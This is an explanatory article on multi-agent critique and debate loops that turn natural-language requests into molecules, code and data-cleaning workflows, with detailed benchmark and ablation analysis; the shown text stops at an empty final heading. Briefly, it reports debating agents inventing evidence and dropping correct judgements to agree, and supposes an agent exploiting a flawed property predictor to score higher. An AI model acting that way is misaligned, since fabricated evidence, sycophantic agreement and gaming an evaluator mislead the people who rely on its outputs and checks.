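# Multi-agent critique and debate for matching structured outputs to natural-language intent

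## What the method does and where it came from

Multi-agent critique and debate is a family of methods for turning a request in ordinary language into an output that must obey strict rules, such as a molecule, a program, a table operation or an image layout. One or more language models propose an output. Other models, or the same model under a different prompt, compare the proposal with the request and report what is wrong with it, and a model then revises it. The cycle repeats until a stopping rule is met. Researchers call each participant an agent, meaning a language model with its own role and prompt, and sometimes its own tools.

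Suppose a chemist asks a model for a benzaldehyde with a hydroxy group at position 4 and a methoxy group at position 3, which is vanillin. The model has to answer in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of characters, and it returns `O=Cc1ccc(OC)c(O)c1`. This is isovanillin, which has the two groups swapped. Chemistry software still reads the line without an error, and the molecule has the same formula (C8H8O3) and weight (152.15 grams per mole) as vanillin. A critic that counts round the ring from the aldehyde finds methoxy at position 4, where the chemist wanted hydroxy, and reports the swap. The revised line, `O=Cc1ccc(O)c(OC)c1`, is vanillin.

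The mistake is easy to make because words and atoms do not match one to one. "Methoxy" is one word, but it stands for a carbon, an oxygen, three hydrogens and the bonds between them. Zhang, Wei and Li (2026), in *Mol-Debate*, a multi-agent system for designing molecules, call this mismatch the text-structure gap. They add that distance in the text can differ from distance in the molecule. In the vanillin string, the two ring carbons marked "1" are direct neighbours in the molecule but have a dozen characters between them. Text similarity is also an unreliable guide to structure. The strings for vanillin and isovanillin differ only in the position of one C, while `CCO`, `OCC` and `C(O)C` all describe ethanol.

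The same problem arises with programs. "Sort the customers by last purchase" is a complete request between colleagues, but the code has to specify how to handle ties and customers who never bought anything. The sorting function may also be hundreds of lines from the call that depends on it. The intent is what the person wants, including what the request leaves unsaid, and the structured output is the output that has to meet that intent.

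### Validity and fit

A structured output should obey the rules of its format and match the person's intent. A program can often check the format, for example by parsing a molecule string with a chemistry toolkit or compiling code. Checking the match to intent usually takes judgement, because the only record of the intent is the person's words, and they leave some of it out. Test suites for code fall between the two. A program runs them, but someone first has to translate the intent into tests, and anything that person forgets goes untested.

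Zhang and colleagues compared models on ChEBI-20, a collection of 33,010 molecules with written descriptions, and found that results on the two tests can differ widely. BioT5, a model trained on chemistry, produced valid molecules 100% of the time but the right molecule only 41.3% of the time. Mol-Instruction, also a chemistry model, was 100% valid and 4% right. GPT-5 mini, a general model working without debate, was 79.4% valid and 17.7% right.

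Fit is hard to measure even with a reference answer. BioT5 scored 0.867 on BLEU, a measure of textual overlap borrowed from machine translation, while another chemistry model, ChemDFM-v1.5, scored only 0.609. Yet ChemDFM-v1.5 found the right molecule more often (53.8%). Exact matching, by contrast, is too strict. Several molecules can satisfy a loose description, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, but a benchmark with one reference answer accepts only one of them. The percentages above may therefore understate fit somewhat, though hardly by enough to make 4% a good score.

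### The loop and its parts

Papers use many names for the same parts. The proposer is also called a "generator" or "developer", and the critic a "debater", "reviewer" or "evaluator". Whatever the names, the general loop looks like this.

| Part | What it does | In the vanillin case |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Writes one or more candidate outputs | Writes the isovanillin string |
| Checker | Tests a candidate with an ordinary deterministic program | Parses the string, computes the weight, finds no fault |
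| Critic | Compares a candidate with the instruction and names what is wrong | Reports the swapped groups |
| Judge | Combines the critics' verdicts and picks an output; may be a model or a fixed rule such as majority vote | Has nothing to combine, since there is one critic |
| Reviser | Changes the output in response to the critique; often the proposer again | Puts the groups in the right places |
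| Instruction rewriter | Edits the request itself between rounds | Could add "counting from the aldehyde carbon" |
| Stopping rule | Ends the loop | No objection remains, or the rounds run out |

A round is one pass of criticism and revision. In each round, the critics usually read the instruction, the candidates and, if the system has a checker, the checker's report. A critique is grounded if it rests on evidence the critic looked up or computed, not just on its reading of the text. In the vanillin case, that evidence would be the output of a program that lists which group is attached to which ring carbon.

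Few systems have all of these parts. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies containing 151 distinct debate designs and found a single judge agent in 38.4% of the designs and a verifier in only 6.0%. Their verifier category includes fact-checking and auditing agents as well as code testing, so deterministic checkers must be rarer still. The review covers papers up to July 2025 and excludes tasks that are not in natural language, so it mostly describes debates over exam questions and mathematics. Anyone building a system for molecules or code should be slow to copy the pattern of using judges more often than verifiers, because those fields, unlike general question answering, have reliable programs that can handle half of the problem with little computation.

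### Three meanings of "converge"

Papers often report that a debate "converged", and the word covers three different events. Halting means that the loop stops. Agreement means that the agents choose the same output. Correctness means that the output meets the intent. Any one of them can happen without the other two, as three runs of the vanillin request would show:

- Halting alone: the last permitted round ends with one critic backing isovanillin and the other backing a different wrong isomer, and the program returns one of the two.
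- Agreement alone: both critics choose isovanillin in the first round, but the loop runs on because its rule demands the same choice twice in a row.
- Correctness alone: the proposer writes vanillin at the first attempt, one critic wrongly objects, and the loop goes on revising.

A programmer can guarantee that a debate halts by capping the number of rounds, and the program can measure agreement by comparing the agents' choices. It cannot measure correctness unless a checker tests for it, so systems tend to use agreement as a stand-in. Some systems do not require even agreement. Mol-Debate, for example, draws one molecule at random if several candidates survive its last round. According to *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), when to end a debate was still an open design question in November 2026. The paper describes the leading systems as running for a fixed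 number of turns with an early exit, for instance on a majority vote.

### Origins: one model, then several

The modern form of the loop dates from the spring of 2023 and began with a single model. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave one language model three prompts. The first produces a draft *y*₀ from the request *x*. The second shows the model *x* and the current draft *y*ₜ and asks for feedback *fb*ₜ. The third asks for a new draft and supplies the whole history:

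*y*ₜ₊₁ = M(*p*_refine ‖ *x* ‖ *y*₀ ‖ *fb*₀ ‖ … ‖ *y*ₜ ‖ *fb*ₜ)

Here M is the model, *p*_refine is the revision prompt and ‖ joins pieces of text end to end. Worked examples in the feedback prompt steer the model towards comments that propose a particular change at a particular spot. In one case, the draft function added the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The feedback was to replace this brute-force approach with the formula N(N+1)/2, and the next draft used it. The cycle ends when the feedback contains a stop signal, or after four iterations at most.

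Across seven tasks and three models (GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4), the average gain was about 20 percentage points, but it varied widely by task. With GPT-4, the share of programs the model sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, and the score for writing a sentence with 20 to 30 required keywords rose from 15.0 to 45.0. The largest gain, from 25.4 to 74.6, was in dialogue, where GPT-4 itself judged which reply was better, a less objective measure than a program's running time. Mathematics scores barely changed (92.9% to 93.1%).

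In mathematics, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions amounted to "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, so there was nothing to revise. The gain grew to more than 5 points when an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures in code optimisation and mathematics, and traced most of them to the critic. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of these failures and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The reviser applied good feedback incorrectly in only 6%.

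They also checked whether the feedback mattered. ChatGPT sped up 23.9% of programs with a single draft, 24.8% when it revised without feedback, 26.0% with vague feedback and 27.5% with specific feedback. About a quarter of the small gain from 23.9% to 27.5% therefore came from trying again.

Later tests on harder reasoning problems gave worse results. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, ran one round of Self-Refine on five sets of puzzles and competition mathematics. Mean accuracy rose from 34% to 36% with GPT-4o, but it fell from 73% to 70% with o3-mini and from 69% to 61% with DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models from early 2025. On the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, DeepSeek-R1's revisions corrected the answer on 5.1% of the problems and broke a correct one on 37.8%. Wan and colleagues were promoting a rival method and picked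 tasks on which self-correction was known to struggle, so these averages are weak evidence about critique in general. The count of broken answers is harder to discount, because it shows the risk of revising work that is already mostly correct.

The multi-agent version followed within two months of Self-Refine. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of one model answer a question independently. They then put the others' answers in each copy's prompt and asked for an updated answer, a step they could repeat. Every copy proposed, criticised and revised answers, with no separate critic, judge or checker.

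One of their word problems asks for the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered 225 and the other gave the correct answer, 595. After reading the second copy's solution, the first changed its answer to 560 and then to 595.

The main experiments used GPT-3.5 with three copies and two rounds, on one hundred problems for each of these two tasks:

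| Method | Arithmetic, % correct | Grade-school maths, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| One model reflecting on its own answer | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| Majority vote of three copies | 69.0 | 81.0 |
| Debate among three copies | 81.8 | 85.0 |

The arithmetic result is strong, but the 4-point lead over voting in grade-school maths could be noise, since each figure has a margin of error of about 3.5 to 4 points. Debate also used more computation. Two rounds among three copies need at least six answers, while a vote among three copies needs three, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. However, Du and colleagues found cases in which every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still ended on the right one, which no vote over the first answers could have produced. Additional rounds helped up to about four. Prompts that made the copies more stubborn led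 to slower agreement and better final answers.

Du and colleagues noted from the start that, although theory does not guarantee consensus, the copies nearly always reached one in practice. The shared answer was sometimes wrong, even though the models confidently affirmed it.

The answers to their tasks were also easier to compare than structured outputs are. Two copies of a model that both answer 595 agree, but two programs can differ on every line and do the same thing, and two different SMILES strings can represent the same molecule. Du and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with written biographies, for which they dropped the majority-vote baseline because the texts were hard to compare. The basic design still spread. Among the designs that Motger and colleagues catalogued, every agent reads every other agent's messages in 72.2%, and messages are passed on unedited in 86.1%.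 The review attributes these choices to convention rather than systematic comparison.

### Two things called debate

The word "debate" already referred to a different method. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a contest in which two agents argue against each other and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The aim was to let people supervise systems whose work they cannot check directly. A recent test, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), found that such debates raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The agents in these debates compete to win, whereas those in the loop for structured outputs work on the same output, and a critic succeeds if the next draft is better.

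Different incentives lead to different failures. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested agents with each incentive on spotting errors in a model's response. Agents defending opposite positions invented evidence and overstated their case to the judge. Agents seeking consensus echoed one another and let real disagreements drop, and a strong model working with a weaker one would abandon a correct judgement to reach agreement. The second kind of failure is more likely in a cooperative loop.

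Motger and colleagues found no widely accepted definition of debate, even in the cooperative sense, so they wrote their own, which requires two or more agents to discuss the same task and be able to put opposing arguments over several rounds. Self-Refine does not meet this definition because it has only one agent. Neither does any system in which a critic sends comments but receives no reply. The vanillin exchange would count as critique but not as debate, because it contains only one correction.

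## The whole loop, worked through for molecules

Mol-Debate has every part of the general loop except a reviser, so no agent edits faulty molecules. Instead, the instruction rewriter rewords the instruction, and the proposers generate new molecules from it. The proposers receive only the instruction, so criticism can affect their molecules only through changes to its wording.

The critics do not read each other's arguments either. Each receives the instruction, the candidates and the checker's report, and returns a selection. Mol-Debate therefore does not meet Motger and colleagues' definition of debate and is closer to a panel that votes repeatedly.

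### Writing the candidates

In a SMILES string, letters stand for atoms, parentheses enclose side branches, and a pair of matching digits marks two atoms that join to close a ring. Lower-case letters mark aromatic atoms, and `@` signs record handedness, which distinguishes a molecule from its mirror image. If a model omits a closing digit, the string describes no molecule, but a misplaced branch usually gives a valid string for the wrong molecule, as with isovanillin.

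Zhang and colleagues use three chemistry models to write candidate molecules: ChemDFM-R-14B, ChemDFM-v1.5-8B and Chem-R-8B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. For each ChEBI-20 description, the first model writes four candidates and the others write two each, so the pool starts with eight. Each candidate comes with a rationale, which the critics also read.

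A general model does the criticising and rewriting. The reasoning is that training on chemistry teaches a model to write plausible molecules but can weaken the general language skill a critic needs to read an instruction closely. The main experiments use GPT-5 mini as critic and rewriter, and most of the ablations (tests that remove or change one part) use the older GPT-4o mini.

### What the checker reports

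The checker is RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit. It parses each string, reports whether it is valid and computes ten numbers:

- molecular weight
- LogP, an estimate of whether the molecule prefers oil to water
- polar surface area
- hydrogen-bond donors
- hydrogen-bond acceptors
- rotatable bonds
- aromatic rings
- the share of carbon atoms that have only single bonds
- QED, a score for drug-likeness
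- molar refractivity

These numbers can reveal a broken string or a molecule of the wrong size, but they reveal little about how the atoms are arranged. All ten are identical for vanillin and isovanillin, and for any molecule and its mirror image, so a critic must use the string to tell such pairs apart.

*MolGVR* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) built its checker from the descriptions themselves. GPT-5.2 turned each ChEBI-20 description into rules such as "two carboxy groups" or "one centre with S configuration". Chemists reviewed the rules to keep ambiguous wording from causing false rejections, and RDKit code then tested every candidate against them. A candidate that failed went to a trained reviser along with the reason it failed.

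The rules were reliable but caught few errors. MolGVR's proposer found the right molecule 57.1% of the time on its own. The checker flagged 183 of 1,414 candidates. Since 1,414 matches the number of molecules the proposer got wrong, about seven in eight wrong molecules seem to have broken no rule. This is partly because the rules cover functional groups, ring systems, counts of atoms and groups, handedness and charge, but not the position of a group on a ring, so isovanillin would pass.

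When the checker did find a fault, naming it helped. The reviser turned 36 of the 183 rejected candidates into the right molecule, while five fresh samples from the proposer recovered only 5 of them. Overall accuracy rose to 58.2%. When Tan and colleagues sent every candidate to the reviser without giving a reason, accuracy fell to 21.8%. They had trained the reviser only on wrong molecules, so it had probably learned to change whatever it was given.

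### From two selections to one pool

Each critic in Mol-Debate chooses one or more molecules that it considers sufficient and adds a short argument. The same model plays both critics, and the paper gives one prompt for the role, so their disagreements probably come more from random sampling than from differences in expertise. *Indibator* (2026), another molecular debate system, instead builds each agent's profile from a real scientist's publications and molecules, so that the agents do not all reason alike.

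The judge is a fixed rule that keeps the molecules every critic chose (the intersection). If there are none, it keeps every molecule that any critic chose (the union). Complete disagreement can therefore leave a larger pool than partial agreement. The rule also ignores majorities. If two critics choose only molecule 2 and a third chooses only molecule 5, it keeps both and treats them equally.

A consensus score measures how far the selections overlap. For each pair of critics, the program divides the number of molecules that both chose by the number that at least one chose, a ratio known as the Jaccard overlap. It then averages over all pairs. With *K* critics and selections *P*₁ to *P*_K:

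*C* = 2 / (*K*(*K* − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} |*P*ᵢ ∩ *P*ⱼ| / |*P*ᵢ ∪ *P*ⱼ|

Two critics form only one pair, so *C* is their overlap. The loop stops early if *C* is at least 0.6 and exactly one candidate remains. Otherwise it runs for four rounds and picks one of the remaining candidates at random.

Between rounds, the instruction and the candidate pool change only if the score *C* is below 0.6. The rewriter then edits the instruction, and the proposers add a new batch of candidates to the pool.

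A hypothetical run shows how these rules interact when the request is for vanillin. Candidate 2 is vanillin, candidate 5 is isovanillin, and candidate 3 is a third isomer, with the hydroxy group next to the aldehyde.

| Round | Pool | Critic A | Critic B | Score | Kept | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | 2, 5 | 2, 3, 5 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2, 5 | Same instruction, no new candidates |
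| 2 | 2, 5 | 2 | 2, 5 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 2 | Rewrite the instruction, add eight candidates |
| 3 | 2, 9 to 16 | 2 | 2 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 2 | Stop and return vanillin |

After round 1, the critics cannot tell the two isomers apart. A clearer instruction might help, but the score is high enough to prevent a rewrite, so they get the same two molecules and the same report again. If both critics kept both molecules every time, the program would pick between vanillin and isovanillin at random after four rounds.

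Round 2 has the reverse problem. The pool has already shrunk to the right molecule, but the score of 0.5 is too low to stop, so the program does a rewrite and generates eight more molecules. Two critics can end the loop early only if both choose the same single molecule. If one of them adds even one more, the score drops to 0.5. Any threshold above 0.5 therefore gives the same exit condition, and raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 only makes rewrites more frequent.

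The test is looser with three critics. If two choose only molecule 2 and the third chooses molecules 2 and 5, the score is 0.67, one candidate remains, and the loop stops.

Spelling can also distort the score. The formulas treat selections as sets of strings, so two spellings of one molecule count as two candidates. To prevent this, the program must first convert each string to its canonical form, the single standard spelling that RDKit can produce for any molecule.

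In one of Zhang and colleagues' case studies, the loop finished with five candidates, four of which met the request, and the random draw picked one of those four. Read literally, the published pseudocode adds new candidates even after the last round fails, so the draw could include molecules that no critic has evaluated. The released program may handle this differently.

### Finding one reference molecule

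Every description in ChEBI-20 is more than 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, according to *LatentChem* (2026). Many contain fragments of the molecule's systematic name (*Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, 2026), so part of the task is translating from one chemical notation to another. The most important score is exact match, the share of descriptions for which the output is the reference molecule.

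Mol-Debate reached 59.82%, against 53.79% for the best single model, ChemDFM-v1.5, which is also one of its proposers. Its strings were valid 99.73% of the time. Similarity to the reference, measured on structural fragments, rose from 0.83 to 0.87. The wrong answers may have been a little closer on average, or there may only have been fewer of them.

Mol-Debate's lead looks less impressive beside MolGVR, which scores 58.2% on the same benchmark by writing one candidate, checking it and making at most one repair. Even without checking, MolGVR's proposer came within three points of Mol-Debate. A better-trained proposer and a panel of critics appear to help roughly equally here, though nobody has combined the two.

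Tan and colleagues also reported a BLEU score of 0.903 for ChemDFM-v1.5, far above Zhang and colleagues' 0.609, although the model's exact-match rate (53.0%) was nearly the same in both papers. Tan and colleagues converted all strings to canonical form before scoring, which probably explains most of the gap.

### Meeting an open request

*Speak-to-Structure* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced S²-Bench, a benchmark that accepts any molecule that meets the request. Two of Mol-Debate's three authors also worked on the benchmark. It has three tasks: editing a given molecule (for example, adding a functional group), optimising a given molecule (for example, raising its LogP) and building a new molecule to a specification, such as a set number of atoms of each kind.

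Its main measure is the weighted success rate. For editing and optimising, this is the success rate multiplied by the new molecule's similarity to the original. Similarity is again a Jaccard overlap, here between the two molecules' sets of structural fragments. For building from scratch, the success rate is instead multiplied by novelty, which is 1 minus the similarity to the closest molecule in a reference database.

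The weighting penalises a model that meets the request by writing an unrelated molecule. BioT5 raised or lowered LogP as asked in 51.6% of cases, but its weighted rate was only 7.9% because its molecules had little in common with the ones it was supposed to improve. Li and colleagues compared both measures with human experts' ratings on six kinds of editing and optimising request. For BioT5, the rank correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.90 with weighting and 0.55 without. Six points are a small sample, but the penalty makes sense because a chemist who asks for an edit wants to keep most of the molecule.

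The figures below are weighted success rates in per cent, except in the last column.

| System | Build | Edit | Optimise | Average | Average without weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chem-R alone | 14.2 | 54.3 | 57.9 | 42.1 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 mini alone | 33.2 | 60.3 | 40.7 | 44.8 | 74.6 |
| Mol-Debate, main system | 26.7 | 64.3 | 60.5 | 50.5 | 75.2 |
| Mol-Debate, GPT-5 mini in every role | 39.6 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 49.0 | 82.1 |

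The main system has the best weighted average, 50.52%, but it does worse than GPT-5 mini alone at building molecules from scratch. The chemistry models that write its candidates are poor at this task (Chem-R met the specification in 21% of cases, ChemDFM-R in 10%), while GPT-5 mini, which is better at it, only chooses among their attempts and rewords the request. When GPT-5 mini also writes the candidates, the weighted rate rises by almost 13 points.

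With GPT-5 mini in every role, the loop also meets more requests overall than the main system. It scores worse on the weighted average because of the optimisation tasks, where GPT-5 mini changes the molecule more than necessary. The case for specialist proposers is therefore strong for tasks that need small changes to an existing molecule, but weak for counting tasks.

The checker could also do the counting. RDKit can count atoms, bonds and functional groups exactly, but the ten numbers in Mol-Debate's report leave out atom counts and most functional groups, so the critics have to count them from the string. Zhang and colleagues withheld LogP, refractivity and QED from the report on tasks that scored those properties, to avoid leaking the evaluation to the critics. That is fair for a benchmark, but a chemist using such a system would have no reason to withhold them.

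### Which parts account for the gain

At first glance, the ablations on ChEBI-20 suggest that every part of the system helps. They use GPT-4o mini as critic and rewriter, which lowers the full system's exact match from 59.82% to 55.42%. The table also lists the proposers' own scores.

| Version | Exact match, % | Valid, % |
|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 55.42 | 100.00 |
| No rewriter | 53.24 | 100.00 |
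| No checker | 50.30 | 97.48 |
| Neither checker nor rewriter | 50.09 | 97.30 |
| Chemistry model as critic and rewriter | 49.42 | 99.88 |
| GPT-4o mini in every role | 2.06 | 87.91 |
| ChemDFM-v1.5 alone | 53.79 | 97.70 |
| ChemDFM-R alone | 49.48 | 97.33 |
| Chem-R alone | 43.85 | 96.64 |

The full loop beats its best proposer by only 1.63 points. With about 3,000 test molecules, each figure has a standard error of around 0.9 points, so the lead may be due to chance. Without the checker and the rewriter, the loop scores almost four points below that proposer. A user whose only available critic is GPT-4o mini would do about as well by running ChemDFM-v1.5 once.

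A random pick from the eight candidates gives a baseline for judging the critics. Half of the candidates come from ChemDFM-R and a quarter from each of the other two models. If each candidate is as accurate as its model's single answer, a random pick would be right about 49.2% of the time and valid about 97.3% of the time. With GPT-4o mini as the critic and neither checker nor rewriter, the loop scored 50.09% and 97.30%, so the critic chose barely better than chance and did not filter out invalid molecules. With the chemistry model as the critic, the loop was right 49.42% of the time, no better than a random pick, even with a checker and rewriting.

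The checker makes the largest contribution in the table, raising exact match by about five points with the rewriter and three without it. Part of this gain comes from filtering, because discarding invalid strings would raise the exact match of a random pick to about 50.5%. The rest suggests that the ten numbers help the critics compare candidates with the description, perhaps because a candidate of the wrong size is easier to spot from its weight than from its string.

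The rewriter adds 2.2 points with the checker and only 0.2 without it. Even the larger gain is hard to interpret, because removing the rewriter also removes the new candidates that follow each rewrite. A fair test would have the proposers generate new molecules from the original wording, and Zhang and colleagues did not run one. On S²-Bench, the weighted average was nearly the same with the rewriter (43.42%) as without it (43.47%). Requests there are short and explicit, so there is little to clarify, and any rewrite risks changing what the person asked for.

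The S²-Bench ablations call for some caution because the paper reports two averages, 44.65% and 43.42%, for what it describes as the same full system with GPT-4o mini. The gap between them is larger than the effect of removing any part.

Using GPT-4o mini in every role gave 2.06%, which is weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that criticism based on language alone is not enough. This version also replaces the proposers, and GPT-4o mini finds the right molecule only 1.73% of the time by itself, so the critics are limited by the molecules they have to choose from. The same loop raised GPT-5 mini from 17.7% to 23.0% and Gemma-4-31b, a general model from Google, from 4.5% to 16.9%, so general models can gain from it when they propose the right molecule often enough. ChemDFM-R in every role gained only half a point.

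Exact match rose slightly with more rounds, from 53.58% with one to 54.33% with two, 55.15% with three and 55.42% with four, a total gain of 1.84 points. After one round, the loop still scored below ChemDFM-v1.5 alone. Each later round adds another look, a reworded instruction and up to eight more candidates, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

More critics did not help. Exact match fell from 55.42% with two critics to 54.85% with three and 53.73% with four. The first drop is within the noise. The second is in the direction we would expect from the judge's rule, because each added critic can remove molecules from the intersection, so one mistaken critic can eliminate the right answer. Under a majority rule, one critic could not do this alone. The threshold mattered about as much, with exact match at 53.61% for a threshold of 0.4, 55.42% for 0.6 and 54.85% for 0.8. At 0.4,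 the loop may stop when one critic has chosen a single molecule and the other still keeps two.

Using a better critic model helped more than adding rounds or critics. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini added 4.4 points. Moving up to the stronger GPT-5.2 added only another 0.24, possibly because GPT-5 mini already finds the right molecule in most cases where the pool contains it. The paper does not report how often the pool contains the right molecule, so its results do not show whether the remaining errors come from the critics or the proposers.

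The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a baseline that takes a majority vote over the same eight candidates. This would only require converting the molecules to a canonical spelling and counting matches, and a molecule that three differently trained models agree on is probably right more often than one written by any single model. Each single model gets one attempt in the comparison, while Mol-Debate needs at least ten model outputs (eight molecules and two selections) and more than forty if it uses all four rounds and rewrites after each of the first three. Some of the six-point lead on ChEBI-20 must come from these extra outputs, but the published figures don't show how much.

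Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, which they expect to matter most in interactive use, and suggest using a stronger judge and stopping earlier. They also note that the checker does not test whether anyone could synthesise a molecule or whether it would have the desired biological effect. Another limit they name is that when several molecules fit a vague request, the choice depends on the critics' preferences, which the user cannot see or set.

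### What the critics in other systems can check

Most other multi-agent systems for molecules start from a molecule or a numerical goal and search for a better molecule. Their critics use different evidence, and the results depend fairly closely on that evidence.

*MT-MOL* (Kim, Jang and Ahn, 2025) describes a system with two critics, a "verifier" and a "reviewer". A "scientist" agent writes a molecule and explains each step of its design. The verifier, also a language model, compares the explanation with the molecule's string and objects if, for example, the explanation mentions a nitro group that the molecule does not have. The reviewer then criticises the design using RDKit. Five other agents select the relevant tools from 154 functions, including the functional-group counts that Mol-Debate's checker lacks. Unlike Mol-Debate, MT-Mol sends criticism directly back to the agent that wrote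 the molecule. In one case, the reviewer complained of too many rotatable bonds. The scientist then shortened a side chain and restored a methoxy group, and the new molecule matched its target perfectly.

MT-Mol scored a total of 15.42 on a benchmark of 23 optimisation tasks, against 12.23 for the best rival. Its agents were told what each task rewarded, while older methods had to discover this by trial. The goal in many tasks is also a molecule close to a known drug, which a language model may have memorised. MT-Mol did badly on goals that RDKit has no formula for. On predicted activity against two enzymes, GSK3β and JNK3, it scored 0.31 and 0.13, while the best rivals scored 0.64 and 0.41.

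Kim and colleagues removed parts of the system on three tasks. Two of them ask for molecules similar to the drugs albuterol and mestranol. On those, removing the tools cut the score from nearly 1.00 to 0.75 and 0.83, but removing either critic lowered it by less than 0.01. On the third task, which balances several properties of the cancer drug osimertinib, removing the reviewer had the largest effect, lowering the score from 0.80 to 0.62, with a wide spread between runs. Criticism seems to have helped more when the goals conflicted.

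*Collaborative Expert LLMs Guided Multi-Objective Molecular Optimization* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes MultiMol, a system that filters candidate molecules once and sends no criticism back to the model that generated them. That model writes a pool of molecules with the requested properties. A second model searches the web for structural features that tend to go with those properties, such as polar groups for a low LogP. It then uses RDKit to detect the features in each candidate and ranks the pool with a simple linear formula. On one task, the candidates lowered LogP by 1.51 on average, and the selected ones lowered it by 2.52. On another task, which combined LogP with polar surface area, the selected molecules were slightly worse than average on LogP because the filter traded some of that improvement for the other goal.

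This is grounded critique, but on these tasks Yu and colleagues' filter estimates LogP and polar surface area, which a checker could calculate directly with RDKit. The approach makes more sense for properties without a formula, such as how well the body absorbs a drug.

*Expert-Inspired Multi-Agent Coordination for Multi-Objective Molecular Optimization* (Zeng, Li and colleagues) presents MAMO, which relies on numerical evaluation and assigns one expert agent to each property. After every round, an evaluation agent computes drug-likeness and ease of synthesis, and uses trained statistical models to predict activity against GSK3β and JNK3. A scheduler then prioritizes the molecules furthest from their target values.

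How much this coordination helped depended on the task. With four goals, MAMO scored 0.671 on a measure of how well a set of molecules covers the possible trade-offs, compared with 0.530 when the agents worked without sharing results and about 0.51 when they took turns in a fixed order. With three goals, one fixed order did about as well as the scheduler (0.760 against 0.762), while another reached only 0.572. The scheduler was useful there because nobody had to know the right order in advance.

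MAMO can work on the two enzyme targets where MT-Mol failed because it has a tool that predicts a score for each. Zeng and colleagues also use these predictions to evaluate the final molecules. An agent that exploited a flaw in the predictor would therefore score higher in every round and in the final evaluation, and only a laboratory test would reveal the error.

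## When a critic repairs more than it damages

Any revision can break an output that was already correct. MolGVR's reviser spoiled many correct molecules when it received every candidate, and an inaccurate critic can do similar harm by sending good outputs back for repair.

Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, measured gains and losses from critique in data cleaning and derived a condition for when the gains are larger. The team, at Meta, used three benchmarks:

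- AutoDCWorkflow supplies a small table and a purpose, such as putting phone numbers into one format. The model writes a workflow, meaning a sequence of cleaning operations.
- MaTElDa supplies tables from the US government site Data.gov with planted errors. The model lists the faulty cells.
- MMTU asks questions about tables. The team used 200 of them, on detecting errors, filling in missing values, matching records and matching columns.

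The study compared one model's answer on each task with the result of a debate of up to three rounds, in which a critic challenged the output and the proposer revised it. It covers four model families and more than 6,000 task-condition pairs (one task run under one set-up), 4,350 of them from a comparison of prompts.

The detection scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged cells that are faulty) and recall (the share of faulty cells the model flags). The workflow score is the share of operations that target an existing column.

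| Model | Detection, alone | Detection, with critic | Workflow, alone | Workflow, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.191 | 0.465 | 0.871 | 0.855 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.078 | 0.388 | 0.796 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.150 | 0.226 | 0.912 | 0.785 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.145 | 0.219 | 0.800 | 0.645 |

Critique helped every model find errors but lowered every model's workflow score, by 1.6 to 15.5 points. The improvement in error detection is well supported for Claude, which did better with a critic on 80 of 100 tables and worse on 11. Gemini's gain was mostly due to formatting. Working alone, it scored zero on 87 tables because the scoring program could not read its output. With stricter formatting instructions, it scored 0.374 alone, and adding the critic raised that by only 0.014.

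Parmar and colleagues attribute the detection gain to the critic removing false flags. That fits the rise in Claude's precision from 0.279 to 0.685. But recall also rose, from 0.172 to 0.441, and removing flags cannot raise recall, so the exchange must also have exposed faulty cells that the first pass missed.

The workflow losses are less certain. None of the four is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although a later run with Claude on 84 tasks found a significant loss of 7 points. The score is also a weak measure of fit to intent, since an operation that deletes the wrong rows gets a full score if it names a real column. A short program that compares column names with the table's header could catch most of the errors it counts. The team also ran Claude's workflows and compared the resulting tables with the correct ones. The share of correct cells was about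 the same without the critic (0.894) as with it (0.899), but more operations failed to run.

### Critique-induced confusion

Parmar and colleagues use the term "critique-induced confusion" for the damage done when a reviser accepts a critic's false objection and makes a correct output worse. Suppose a workflow is meant to put the dates in a table of restaurant inspections into one format, and the first version does so. The critic objects that two rows with the same restaurant name are duplicates, but they are two different branches. The reviser then adds a step that deletes one of the rows.

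In transcripts of 50 workflow tasks, the critic's default instructions were to look for errors and challenge every claim. It raised an average of 23.5 points per task, and the reviser accepted 95.3% of them. Workflows grew to an average of 13.3 operations, compared with 10.3 for a model working alone, and 51.9% of the operations added during debate addressed no real problem in the data.

The damage came mainly from these additions. With or without a critic, the workflows covered about 79% of the columns that needed cleaning, but the share of targeted columns that needed cleaning fell from 46% to 35% with the default critic.

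Critique did the most harm where the first workflow was good. Debate lowered the score by 6.3 points on tasks where the single model scored at least 0.95, and raised it by 3.2 on tasks where the single model scored below 0.60. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, because tasks picked for an unusually low score tend to score higher on any second attempt. The rest is because a good draft has more correct parts that debate can make wrong.

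### The benefit condition

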